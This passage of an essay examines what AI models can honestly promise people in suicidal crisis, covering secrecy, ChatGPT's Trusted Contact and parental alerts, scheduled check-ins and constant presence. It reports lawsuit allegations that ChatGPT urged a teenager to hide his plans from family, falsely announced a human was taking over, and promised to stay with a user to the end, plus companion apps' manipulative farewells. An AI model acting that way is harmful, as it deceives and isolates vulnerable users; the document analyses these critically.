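A user who asks for secrecy has at least chosen it, but an assistant that suggests it is helping to cut the user off from people who might help. That is wrong whether or not anyone asked for a promise. An assistant can also isolate a user without using the word "secret", by telling them that their family wouldn't understand or that it knows them better than their friends do.

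The best-known allegation of this kind is in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Matthew and Maria Raine filed in August 2025 after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their complaint alleges that Adam told ChatGPT he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where his family would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to leave it and replied, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT advised him on another occasion not to open up to his mother about his pain.

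In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had broken its terms of use and got around its safety measures, and that the complaint quoted his chats without their full context. The referrals may matter a great deal to whether the company is liable, but they don't rebut the allegation about secrecy, because a chatbot could recommend a crisis line 100 times and still tell a boy to hide what he wanted his family to notice.

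No court appears to have decided whether the Raines' allegations are true. They sued in San Francisco, where the superior court now handles similar suits together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents other plaintiffs, expected three more suits to join that group in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI in the same week.

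Laura Reiley's essay *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life*, published in the New York Times in August 2025, describes how her daughter, Sophie Rottenberg, used a prompt that turned ChatGPT into a therapist called Harry. Harry gave Sophie much sensible advice and encouraged her to seek professional help. Reiley complained that it catered to Sophie's impulse to hide how bad things were, though she did not accuse it of killing Sophie. In an account quoted by Psychiatric Times, Reiley says Sophie also asked Harry to improve her final note to lessen her parents' pain.

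Reiley asked whether the chatbot, Harry, should have been programmed to report the danger to someone who could intervene. She also acknowledged that a human therapist might have sent Sophie to hospital, and that fear of this may be why Sophie didn't tell her therapist. If chatbots had reported people too, Sophie might have told nobody. One family's experience can't settle which policy would save more lives, but it shows that a chatbot can help keep a secret without promising to.

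Whiteside says suicidal people share scripts online that tell a chatbot never to refer them to professionals. An assistant that follows such a script has in effect agreed to secrecy before the conversation begins. She suggests that the assistant decline to act as a therapist and say, "Let's figure out who in your life you might talk to about this." The assistant should do this even if it has been acting as a therapist since the user pasted in the script weeks ago.

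### A reply that is true and short

The worst answer to "Promise you won't tell anyone" is "Of course. This stays between us." It is false, and it also makes the assistant the user's sole confidant. A full account of data retention would be accurate, but a frightened person would stop reading it. For an adult using an assistant that can't contact anyone, something like this is better:

"I can't promise that. I won't be contacting anyone myself, but the company stores our chats and people there can sometimes read them. I do want to hear what's going on. Are you thinking about killing yourself?"

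The refusal comes first so that the user can't mistake what follows for agreement. The next sentence gives the facts the user needs to decide how much to say. If the user has set up an alert to a chosen contact, the assistant has to mention that here too. The reply ends with a direct question about suicide, so that answering it is the easiest next step for the user.

If the user asks, "So you'll send the police?", the assistant can answer, "I can't send them, but I can't speak for everything the company might do, so I won't promise they'll never come. What worries you most about that?"

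The user may instead write, "Forget it, then." The assistant shouldn't promise secrecy it can't guarantee to keep them talking. It can say, "You don't have to tell me everything. Can you tell me whether you're safe right now?" It can also mention a more confidential service staffed by people. In Britain it might add, "You can ring Samaritans on 116 123 without giving your name."

If the user has already harmed themselves, the assistant should leave any discussion of privacy until later. When someone writes that they have taken something and don't want anyone to know, it is enough to reply, "I can't promise that. Please call 999 now."

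### When the user is a minor

Mental Health First Aid International advises a more directive approach with adolescents. If a young person is reluctant to seek help, the helper should make sure that somebody close to them knows. An assistant can't ensure this, but it can urge an adolescent more strongly than an adult to tell someone. In one guide, Mental Health First Aid recommends telling adolescents that anything affecting their safety, including suicidal thoughts, may need to be shared with someone who can act.

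To a user who has said she is 14, the assistant might reply:

"I can't promise that. A parent might get an alert if your account is linked to theirs and it looks like you're in danger. I think an adult you trust should know about this, and you can choose who. Are you thinking about killing yourself?"

Telling her about the alert may stop her from saying more, but otherwise she might learn about it when her mother walks in holding a phone. Letting her choose which adult to tell gives back some of the control that the refusal took away. If she picks an aunt or a teacher, the assistant can help her write the message, and it should keep returning to the subject until she has sent it or said why she can't.

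### When the family is the danger

Now suppose a 16-year-old writes, "Promise you won't tell anyone. My dad will kill me if he finds out." Many teenagers say this about a bad school report, but some mean it. The usual advice to tell a parent could get this user hurt, so the assistant needs to find out which he means before suggesting anyone:

"I can't promise nobody will ever see this. I won't suggest you tell your dad. Are you afraid he'd hurt you? Could he see this chat or get an alert about it?"

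The person most likely to read the conversation may live with the user. If the user's father checks the phone or would receive an alert, the user should know that before he writes anything else. It may be safer for him to continue by phone from a friend's house or a school office. The assistant then asks about suicide as directly as it would with anyone else. It shouldn't suggest keeping a written safety plan where the father might find it.

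When a third party reports that someone else is suicidal, 988 Lifeline normally wants the caller's name. It supports anonymity if revealing who called could increase the danger to either person, and gives a victim of interpersonal violence as an example. Although that rule protects people who report someone else's danger, the same reasoning applies to a suicidal user whose father would punish him for talking.

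Advising this user not to tell his father is different from what the Raines allege, provided the assistant helps him find someone else to tell, such as a relative who lives elsewhere, a doctor, a teacher, a friend's parent or a child protection helpline. If he is in immediate danger from his father, he needs the police or another emergency service now.

He may well ask whether the teacher would keep it secret. In many places teachers have to report abuse, so the assistant shouldn't promise secrecy on the teacher's behalf either. It can suggest that he first ask the teacher, "If I tell you something about home, who would you have to tell?"

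## Permission given in advance to tell someone

Advance permission is consent, given while calm, for someone to tell a named person if a crisis comes. It lets a user who has been through a crisis before decide ahead of time who may know, instead of having to decide on the spot when asking for secrecy during a crisis. A safety plan may name the same person, but it relies on the user to contact them, while advance permission lets someone else do it.

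### Older arrangements in psychiatry

Psychiatric patients have made similar arrangements for decades. The simplest is the crisis card, which *Preventing compulsory admission to psychiatric inpatient care* describes as a way for patients to state how they want to be treated in an emergency. The card may also name people the patient trusts. A psychiatric advance directive states the patient's treatment preferences for a time when they may be unable to decide, and the patient can write and sign it alone. A joint crisis plan has similar content, but the patient and the treatment team write and sign it together.

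The Ulysses contract takes its name from Homer's hero, who told his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely, and to ignore him if he begged for release. In the psychiatric version, also called a self-binding directive, a patient agrees to compulsory admission or treatment in a later crisis even if they refuse it then. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that the patient can't revoke it in the circumstances it was written for. Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008, but according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, very few patients complete one.

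Trials of advance directives and joint crisis plans have mostly measured compulsory admissions, with fairly encouraging results. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) studied 394 French patients with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder, all of whom had been in hospital against their will within the past year. The researchers randomly offered half of them help with a directive from a peer worker, someone with personal psychiatric experience. Over the next year, 27.0% of that group had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9% of the others (adjusted odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.92).

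It isn't clear that the documents themselves did this. If the directive group had had the same rate of compulsory admission as the comparison group, about 25 more of its members would have been admitted that way, but staff followed a directive during a crisis for only 22 people. Time with a peer worker may also have helped, and the treating clinicians knew which group each patient was in. Nearly as many people entered hospital in the directive group (70) as in the comparison group (79), so the main difference was whether they went willingly.

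Tinland and colleagues cite a 2019 meta-analysis of five trials in which such statements cut the risk of compulsory admission by 25%. *Zero Tolerance for Coercion* describes a different analysis, which covered six trials of shared decision-making more broadly and found only a weak association.

The evidence on self-harm is much thinner. *Crisis-focused psychosocial interventions for borderline personality disorder* describes a trial of joint crisis plans with 88 people. The trial found no significant difference in how many people self-harmed (odds ratio 1.9, 0.53 to 6.5) or how often (rate ratio 0.74, 0.34 to 1.63), but both intervals include a large benefit and a large harm. *Supported Decision‐Making Interventions in Mental Healthcare* (Francis, Hazelton and Wilson, 2024) reviewed 140 articles on involving patients in planning their treatment and found mixed results for self-harm and suicide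 attempts. These studies concern treatment plans, so they offer little guidance on whether a message to a friend would prevent an attempt.

### Trusted Contact, step by step

ChatGPT has had a limited form of advance permission since May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that an adult user can name one other adult in the app's settings. ChatGPT then invites that person, and the feature works only if they accept within a week.

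From then on, automated systems look for signs that the user may be talking about suicide in a way that raises a serious safety concern. If they find any, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, encourages the user to get in touch first, and suggests ways to start. A small team of trained people then reviews the case, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour. According to OpenAI, these reviewers see a conversation only if the user has received the warning.

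If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short notice that says suicide came up in a potentially worrying way and asks them to check in. The notice includes no part of the conversation. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises the contact to ask plainly about suicide. If the contact can't reach the user, they should try another way or consider asking another trusted person to check, and call emergency services if the danger may be immediate. OpenAI also tells contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the user safe, which is fair to them but means that nobody has committed to coming to the user.

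Either the user or the contact can withdraw. The user can remove the contact in settings, and OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* says the contact then gets a brief notice. A contact who wants to stop after accepting must write to the company's support staff. OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact* says this can take up to a week.

Although an hour is quick for a review team, it is far too slow to help someone about to act, and OpenAI says the feature is not an emergency service.

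### Alerts to parents

OpenAI introduced its alerts to parents in September 2025. They require the parent's and teenager's accounts to be linked. Either person can propose the link, and the other has to accept it.

The teenager therefore consents to more than the alerts. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists many other settings that come with linking the accounts, including hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and the teenager can't change the ones the parent manages. A parent who pays for the phone can also make accepting the link a condition of having the phone. The teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but the parent will be notified and may want to know why.

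| | Trusted Contact | Alerts to parents |
|---|---|---|
| User | Adult with a personal account | Teenager with a linked account |
| Who agrees | User and contact | Teenager and parent |
| Starting position | Off until the user names someone who accepts | On once the accounts are linked |
| Reasons for a notice | Serious concern about suicide | Serious concern about self-harm or disordered eating; loss of the account over violence |
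| Conversation included | No | No |
| If the user withdraws | Contact gets a notice | Parent gets a notice |

OpenAI says in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it would rather sometimes alarm parents when there is no real danger than stay silent. This preference is easier to defend for a 14-year-old than for an adult, because parents' duty to look after their child doesn't depend on the child's consent, but it is harder to defend if the parent is the one putting the child in danger.

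The alerts stop when the account moves out of the teenage version of ChatGPT at 18. Nothing replaces them unless the user sets up a trusted contact, so an 18-year-old who has had crises may lose this protection without choosing to.

### Whether users know about it

People can't give permission in advance if they learn about the arrangement only in a crisis. In September 2026, NPR reported that its reporter, her editor and several other users they asked had never received a notice about ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature. When a producer then opened a new account, ChatGPT had her choose a voice but didn't mention the feature. OpenAI's help page invites users to ask ChatGPT how to manage their trusted contact, but when the producer asked about the feature, the chatbot at first denied having it and corrected itself only when challenged.

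An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that the feature didn't yet work in voice mode, which leaves out anyone too upset to type, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting it up when someone typing shows suicidal thoughts and significant distress. For some users, that will be a very bad time to fill in a form. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no figures. A few journalists' experiences can't show how many users know about the feature, but OpenAI could show this by publishing one figure.

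The specialists NPR consulted saw some value in this option. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, wanted OpenAI to offer it to all users before any emergency. She called it "a small step in the right direction" but said it puts responsibility back on the user (Chatterjee, 2026, *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis*). She would prefer that a trained 988 counsellor could join the conversation as soon as someone mentions suicide.

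Ursula Whiteside, whose peer groups had asked for something like Trusted Contact, found it simple to set up, though she thought it might be harder for someone very upset. Psychologist Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, expected people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts to be more reluctant to respond to a chatbot's prompt. She also said a chatbot can't reproduce the work a trained clinician does with a patient to choose whom to name. Even so, she saw the feature as one more opportunity for human support.

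Wilcox's proposal would help people who have nobody to name, and it wouldn't depend on a decision made months earlier. But a counsellor is a stranger, and the people in Whiteside's groups wanted someone they had chosen. A company could offer both a counsellor and a chosen contact.

### What the permission binds

Suppose a woman names her brother in March as someone ChatGPT may notify in a crisis. In June, ChatGPT warns her that it may notify him, and she opens the settings to remove him. If she can, it is unclear what her permission in March achieved. If she can't, the company is acting on wishes she no longer has.

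Many people who have lived through such changes of mind would want the company to follow the earlier decision. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 932 people with bipolar disorder. Of these, 77% thought it was a good idea to respect an advance care plan even if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode of illness. Among supporters who explained why, 89% said that illness distorted their thinking. One wrote, "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon."

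The survey may overstate support. Only about 6% of those on the charity's mailing list completed it, and respondents read at the start of the question that some people think such a statement is a good idea. The minority's reasons also matter. Of the 65 opponents whose explanations the researchers analysed, 26 thought their views were still valid when they were unwell.

In *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth (2020) argue for following the later decision of patients who asked in advance for compulsory admission because they didn't trust themselves to resist suicidal impulses. These patients usually remain able to make decisions, even in a crisis. When they do, their wish to leave is a real choice, even if they agreed beforehand to stay. Lundahl and colleagues also doubt that compulsory care helps these patients, since it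 may weaken their ability to cope. They accept that clinicians may override a patient who has lost the capacity to decide, if the care is beneficial.

Each side may be right about different people. A person can lose capacity during severe mania and regain it later, while someone in despair may keep it throughout. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* therefore proposes that a self-binding directive should take effect only if an assessment finds that the patient has lost the capacity to decide about treatment. A company's reviewer can't make that assessment from a chat, and so can't reliably tell whether the woman has lost the ability to decide or has learned something about her brother that makes him the wrong person to tell.

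That is a good reason to let her remove him. A message to a brother is much milder than a locked ward, so it needs less justification, and the argument against compulsory care applies less strongly here. But she can't make her brother forget what he has learned, and he may call the police, which could put her in hospital against her will.

The permission can still help a good deal even if she can withdraw it. Like any consent, it doesn't oblige her to do anything, but it changes what happens if she does nothing. Without it, her brother hears only if she manages to ask for help. Once she has given it, she has to open the settings and confirm his removal to keep him from hearing, and many people in that state won't.

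She also can't remove him without his being notified. The notice doesn't include her reason, but they could have agreed in March that he would ring her if he ever received one. Being notified makes it harder for her to withdraw, so she should know about the notice when she names him.

A company could go further and let users choose at setup to have any later removal of their contact take effect only after a day. This would give more weight to the decision they made while calm, without anyone having to judge their capacity. However, users would still need a way to remove the contact immediately if that person had become dangerous, and someone in a suicidal crisis could use it too.

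OpenAI describes removal only through the settings, so an objection typed into the chat may change nothing. If the woman writes "don't tell my brother", the assistant shouldn't reply "all right". It could say, "Telling me doesn't cancel it. You can remove him in Settings, and he'd get a message saying so. What are you afraid would happen if he knew?" If the assistant tells her how to withdraw, she may miss a useful call, but if it conceals this, she no longer consents in any meaningful sense. OpenAI should also explain whether removing a contact during the review stops the notice, because its instructions to users don't cover this.

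### Hard cases

**The belief that one is a burden.** Lockman points out that seriously suicidal people often believe others would be better off without them. Someone who believes this is unlikely to ask a friend for anything. The invitation can help a little, because a friend who accepts has read what the role involves and agreed to it. But if the friend misses the email, ChatGPT will report only that it couldn't confirm them, and the user may take this as a rejection. The assistant should therefore suggest talking to the friend first. OpenAI offers the wording "Would you feel comfortable being that person for me?", which makes it easy to refuse. It is also better to hear a refusal in person, since the user can't reinvite someone who has declined in the app.

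OpenAI recommends a family member or close friend as the contact, but some users have neither. The assistant shouldn't press them to name a person they barely know, who might not know how to respond to a notice. Even a well-chosen contact may be asleep or abroad. The feature allows only one contact, but users with several friends can make a private arrangement with all of them.

**A dangerous contact.** A controlling partner may insist on being the contact, and a notice that the user has discussed suicide could be used against them in a custody dispute. Before the user names anyone, the assistant can ask, "If they got a message tonight saying you'd been talking about suicide, what would they do?" The question also helps rule out people who are likely to panic or lecture. Before a user removes a contact they now fear, the assistant should explain that the contact will be notified. A domestic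 violence service can help the user decide how to remove the contact safely. A teenager who is afraid of a linked parent faces the same problem, because unlinking the accounts also notifies the parent.

A novelist working on a suicide scene might set off a false alarm and be warned that ChatGPT may notify her sister. She can explain in the chat, but so could someone in real danger who wanted to stop the review, so the reviewers can't rely on her explanation alone. One mistaken notice may frighten the sister for half an hour. Repeated mistakes would do more damage, because the sister might stop responding and the novelist might stop writing openly. OpenAI's sample notice includes a warning that the system can misinterpret a conversation, which should encourage the sister to ring and ask instead of assuming the worst. Afterwards, the assistant should ask the novelist whether the alarm was entirely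 wrong, since someone could also say so out of embarrassment. If it was, the assistant can help her write to her sister, "It was for the book, but thank you for ringing."

### When to suggest it

The best time for a user to give this permission is after a crisis has passed but while they still remember what it was like. In *Patient perspectives on an intervention after suicide attempt*, Michaud, Dorogi and colleagues (2021) interviewed 41 people treated at a Swiss hospital, most of whom judged the hospital's programme only from a description. They generally thought the emergency ward was the wrong place to write a joint crisis plan. One said questions were infuriating on the day of admission, but talking felt easier the day after. Some welcomed meetings with their family and others found them intrusive, so an assistant shouldn't assume that a user wants relatives involved.

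Suppose Neil, the joiner who made a safety plan one night, returns a week later for help pricing a staircase and mentions that Sunday went better. The assistant can say, "I'm glad. While things are calmer, would you want Gaz or Ruth told if it got that bad again and you couldn't message them yourself?" If the service allows only one contact, Gaz may be better because he lives ten minutes away and can knock on the door.

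If the assistant has no such feature, Neil can still give permission in advance by telling Gaz, "If I miss five-a-side twice and don't answer you, ring Ruth." Gaz can notice both signs himself, and no company has to read Neil's chats.

The night Neil first wrote, it was too late to set up a contact. Gaz would have had a week to accept, and an invitation wouldn't have told him that Neil needed him immediately. A direct message brought him over that night. An assistant talking to someone who may act soon should help them reach a person or emergency services instead of setting up a contact.

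Even if the user has a trusted contact, the assistant shouldn't wait for that person to be notified or say that help is on its way. The reviewers may decide not to send a notice, and the contact may not see it until morning. The assistant can say, "Your brother might get a message, but I don't know when. Can you ring him now?"

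## What the assistant may promise about itself

The invented conversation at the start ended with the user asking, "Will you be here tomorrow?" Whether "Always" is true depends on the software and the company that runs it. It sounds like the kindest answer, but the user may rely on it long before finding out whether it is true.

### Testing the usual promises

To keep a promise about a later chat, an assistant needs some means of acting, and the software has to carry the promise over to that chat. Even then, the company may prevent the assistant from keeping it by replacing the model, limiting how many messages a user may send, or ending certain conversations.

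| Promise | Can the assistant do it? | Will it remember? | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm always here" | It can reply when the user writes, if the service is working | Perhaps only parts of earlier chats | Message limits, and which model replies |
| "I'll check on you tomorrow" | Only if it has scheduled a message | The scheduled task holds the instruction | Who can schedule messages, and how many |
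| "I won't leave" | It can keep replying in this chat | Mostly, within one chat | Whether chats about suicide get cut off |
| "A person is taking over" | Only if staff are ready to join | Makes no difference | Whether any such staff exist |

"I'm always here" seems the most harmless of these promises. *Tell Everyone* (Cole, 2026) tells the story of Austin Gordon, who died by suicide in October 2025, aged 40. Earlier that year he told ChatGPT he was still in love with the woman he had just left. It replied, "You can keep talking to me, no matter what you do. I promise." His mother has since sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that the company used ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations to create deeper intimacy.

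No company offers its service on those terms. A company can close an account or withdraw the model a user has been confiding in. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying subscribers after many users complained.

An assistant's memory is less dependable than it looks. Even OpenAI's safety summaries carry only some context forward, though Cole writes that ChatGPT remembers everything a user says. An assistant might recall a user's nickname for months but forget the plan they made on Tuesday. A user who hears the nickname will naturally assume the assistant remembers the plan too.

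### The handover message in the Shamblin case

Zane Shamblin died by suicide in Texas on July 25, 2025, aged 23, two months after finishing a master's degree. His parents are suing OpenAI, and their allegations appear in Lanier Law Firm's *Amended Complaint* (2026). CNN's *You're not rushing. You're just ready*, by Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera, draws on nearly 70 pages of chats from his last hours and excerpts from thousands more.

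In early July, after Shamblin wrote about giving himself permission not to want to exist, ChatGPT replied, "i'm letting a human take over from here." It said this person was trained to support him and told him to "hang tight". When he asked whether it could really do that, it answered, "nah, man – i can't do that myself," and said the message popped up automatically when a conversation got heavy. The complaint and CNN's report give the same wording. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT contacted nobody and instead encouraged him to keep talking to it.

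ChatGPT's explanation may be wrong, since chatbots often describe their own workings inaccurately. The user saw a promise that nobody had arranged to keep, whether a separate safety system inserted the message or the model produced it.

ChatGPT made the promise again on the night Shamblin died, near the end of a conversation of more than four and a half hours. According to the complaint, it did so in reply to five farewell messages in a row, and only one of those replies mentioned the 988 crisis line. Shamblin had learned three weeks earlier that no human would come, so even if OpenAI had set up a real handover by then, he would have had little reason to believe the announcement.

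OpenAI told CNN that the situation was "incredibly heartbreaking" and that it was reviewing the filings. It said it had updated ChatGPT's default model in early October to recognise distress better and guide people towards real-world support. The statement, as Kuznia and colleagues quote it, doesn't address the handover message. The case is now part of the coordinated proceeding in California. Tech Justice Law, which helps represent the family, says they are the first plaintiffs to accuse OpenAI and its chief executive of manslaughter. We can't tell from the chats whether a real handover would have saved him.

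Falsely promising to transfer a user to a person is more dangerous than most false reassurance because it tells the user to wait for help that isn't coming. An assistant that can't make the transfer should say, "I can't bring a person into this chat. You can reach one on 988 now." If the service has staff, it should show a handover message only after one of them has accepted the conversation. The message should also include what to do if the handover fails: "Maya, a counsellor, is joining. If she isn't here in two minutes, or things get worse, call 988."

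The complaint also quotes promises that ChatGPT may well have been able to keep. In June it told Shamblin, "i'll be here tomorrow. or the day after," and it was there the next day. In the same message, it told him that he didn't have to text his parents, who had been trying to reach him. If the family is right, the message harmed him by offering the chatbot's company as a reason to do without his parents' company.

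CNN reports that, near the end, ChatGPT told him his story wouldn't be forgotten, "not by me". An assistant should never promise to remember someone after their death. It probably can't keep that promise, and even if it could, making it would make dying seem like less of a loss.

### Why follow-up matters

The promise "I'll check on you tomorrow" is attractive because checking on people may save lives. Homan and colleagues cite research in which only 35% of patients attended a follow-up appointment within a week of leaving hospital, and 55% within a month. For the others, a letter or text may be the only sign that anyone remembers them.

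The best-known trial is Jerome Motto and Alan Bostrom's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention* (2001). They studied 843 people who had been in hospital for depression or suicidal thoughts and had declined or dropped out of further treatment. About half, chosen at random, received short letters at least four times a year for five years. The letters expressed concern and asked for nothing. A staff member who had met the patient in hospital wrote them, varied the wording, and answered any replies.

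During the first two years, 1.8% of the people sent letters died by suicide, compared with 3.5% of the others. The gap then narrowed and was gone after fourteen years. Homan and colleagues write that the early letters significantly reduced suicide deaths, but this is true only of the first two years, and the difference is based on about two dozen deaths. The result is still remarkable because hardly any suicide prevention trial has shown an effect on deaths.

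Later trials have been less consistent. In *Postcards from the EDge* (2005), Carter and colleagues randomised 772 Australians treated in hospital for self-poisoning and sent half of them eight postcards over a year. The share who poisoned themselves again hardly differed (15.1% with postcards, 17.3% without), but the total number of repeat episodes fell by nearly half, much as in the jail trial of safety plans. Beautrais and colleagues (2010) tested six postcards in New Zealand and found no effect once they allowed for how often participants had harmed themselves before.

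Text messages are closer to what an assistant could send. Comtois and colleagues (2019) randomised 658 American soldiers and marines with suicidal thoughts to usual care alone or usual care plus eleven caring texts over a year. The texts had no significant effect on either main outcome (current suicidal thoughts, and incidents serious enough to need hospital admission or evacuation). Fewer recipients reported a suicide attempt (9% against 15%), but that was a secondary outcome, and testing several outcomes makes it more likely that one will look good by chance.

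Follow-up contact on its own is therefore promising but unproven. Because it costs little and seems unlikely to do much harm, a hospital can reasonably send the letters anyway.

### Whether software can be the sender

The Australian postcards used standard wording, so a computer could have addressed and posted them. If a standard postcard can reduce repeat self-poisoning, perhaps a scheduled message from an assistant can too.

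The people who received those cards knew, however, that a hospital had treated them and that somebody there could read a reply. No published trial appears to have compared the effects of the same caring message sent to people at risk by a person and by a program. Homan and colleagues say it is unclear how brief contacts work, and list social support and knowledge of where to get help among the possible explanations. A message from software can remind someone where to get help as well as a postcard can, but it can't truthfully tell them that somebody has been thinking about them.

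In research on ordinary emotional support, *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak found that replies written by an AI made people feel more heard than replies written by other people, but that people felt less heard when they knew a reply came from an AI. A company could exploit this by signing its check-ins "Maya", but that would be lying to someone in crisis, who would discover the lie as soon as they asked Maya to ring them. The study suggests that a check-in labelled as coming from an AI may do less good than a letter from a nurse, and developers should find out how much less before advertising it as follow-up care.

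### When "I'll check in tomorrow" is true

Until recently, an assistant's promise to message a user later was nearly always false, because most assistants could only reply. *ChatGPT just got a feature you'll actually use every day* (Sood, 2026) reported in June that ChatGPT could run one-time and recurring tasks on a schedule the user sets, with up to three active tasks on the cheapest paid plan and 15 on the Pro and Enterprise plans. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), free users have been able to set up three since August. Their tasks can run once or repeat at most once a day, and they run in "flexible scheduling windows", so free users shouldn't count on a message arriving at exactly nine.

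Some assistants can now also act without a specific request. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, which OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls "always-on agents". Users give them goals and, as OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains, define what they may do on their own. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that they became available on a cheaper subscription in December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says they "find ways to help before you ask", such as by noticing a higher internet bill or a refund the user could claim. Such an agent could presumably send a message at breakfast, but it wouldn't necessarily detect that the user has stopped getting up, or respond appropriately.

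"I'll check in tomorrow" is true only if the assistant has created the task, the app has confirmed it, and the message will reach the user where they will see it. An assistant that can schedule messages but hasn't done so should say "I can set up a message" and then do it. One that can't should help the user set a phone alarm or, better, ask a friend to call them.

Suppose that, on the night he made his safety plan, Neil had asked the assistant to check on him in the morning. After creating the task, it could say, "I've set a message for tomorrow morning. It'll just say 'Morning, how was the night?' in case someone else sees your phone. If you don't answer, nobody gets told, so could Gaz ring you as well?" The message should be neutral because a child or an employer might see a notification that mentions suicidal thoughts.

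Neil also needs to know what happens if he doesn't answer. When a patient fails to answer a nurse, she can try again, ring the next of kin or ask a colleague to visit. Software could be built to react to silence too, but silence is a poor sign of trouble. Suppose 1,000 users ask for a morning message, ten of them come to harm overnight and can't reply, and another 300 just don't open it. Then 310 people are silent, and only about 3% of them are in trouble. At that rate, alerting a friend might be reasonable if the user had agreed beforehand, but sending the police to 310 homes would not be. An assistant therefore shouldn't say "I'll know if something's wrong."

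### Constant presence and dependence

There is a good case for an assistant that is available at any hour. Suicidal thoughts are often worst when friends are asleep, and Saltz and Leibowicz list constant availability among the features that draw people to chatbots. They also argue that an assistant that could help but cuts off the conversation in effect abandons the user, and that this may itself be a harm.

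The Shamblins have asked the court to make OpenAI program ChatGPT to end conversations automatically when self-harm or suicide comes up. Their request is understandable after what they read in their son's chats, and it would have ended his last chat hours before he died. But it would also end conversations in which the assistant was persuading someone to call their sister. If a court granted it, "I won't leave" would become false in the chats where users most want to hear it. Under a better rule, the assistant would stop taking part in anything that encourages suicide but keep helping the user reach a person. Anthropic drew a similar line in 2025, when it let some Claude models end persistently abusive chats but told them not to do so when a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else.

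The case against promising constant presence is that it can make other people seem unnecessary. PolitiFact quotes a message from the Raine case in which ChatGPT told Adam that it had seen his darkest thoughts and was "still here. Still listening. Still your friend." Friends and parents can't match that promise, because they sleep, get things wrong and sometimes fail to ring back, but they can visit in person.

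Companies have commercial reasons to encourage users' attachment to chatbots. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners. In roughly two cases in five, the chatbot answered the goodbye with a manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty for leaving or hinted at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such messages increased engagement after the goodbye by up to fourteen times. People stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. One of the six apps, built for wellbeing, sent no such messages, so developers can avoid them.

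It is harder to show that heavy use makes people lonelier. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks, and those who used it most each day reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence. But the researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation, not the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to it more.

The largest developers' published rules already exclude much of this. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not tell even white lies, which would include "I'll always be here". Under the same document, Claude may support someone who relies on it emotionally but should also help that person find other support, and reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. In late 2025 OpenAI added a passage to its Model Spec that discourages language likely to foster isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.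 The company's own example of a good reply from that autumn included "I can be here anytime", but it arguably meets this standard because the rest of it pointed the user towards other people.

Goodbyes need particular care in a crisis because an assistant sometimes has good reason to delay them. Asking "Before you go, are you safe right now?" may be a reasonable safety check, but it also prolongs the chat. If the user answers, "I'm going downstairs to sit with my mum," the assistant should say "Good, go," even if they were halfway through a plan. It should not ask what the user is going to tell her, as a companion app designed to keep users chatting would.

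### Bargains

Users sometimes offer to do something safe if the assistant promises something in return, such as "I'll call if you promise to stay." Because the call is worth having, the assistant can agree to a small part of the request: "Yes, keep this open while you ring. If you write, I'll answer. I can't hear the call, so tell them what you told me." It should also tell the user to stay on the line if the chat stops working. A voice conversation may cut out as soon as the phone call begins, and a user who agreed to call only if the assistant stayed might hang up.

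If a user says, "I'll stay alive as long as you keep talking to me," accepting that commitment is dangerous because it makes the user's life depend on a phone battery and a message limit. But refusing outright would sound as if the assistant were leaving. The assistant can say, "I'll keep answering, but this app could stop working, and you'd matter just as much if it did. Let's wake someone else up too. Who's nearest?" If it knows the user is close to a message limit, it should say so while there is still time to find somebody.

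An assistant must never grant the request "Stay with me until I do it." The Shamblins allege that ChatGPT in effect did so when it told their son on his last night that it was with him "all the way". An assistant that agrees is keeping the person company during a suicide, and may remove the fear of dying alone that was holding them back. But someone who asks for company is still reaching out, and the assistant can respond to that: "I won't stay with you for that. I'll stay while you get help. Call 999 now." If the user hesitates, the assistant can say, "You don't want to be on your own. Who could be with you in the next few minutes?" It should repeat the emergency number in each reply and shouldn't drift into talking about the user's favourite songs while they wait.

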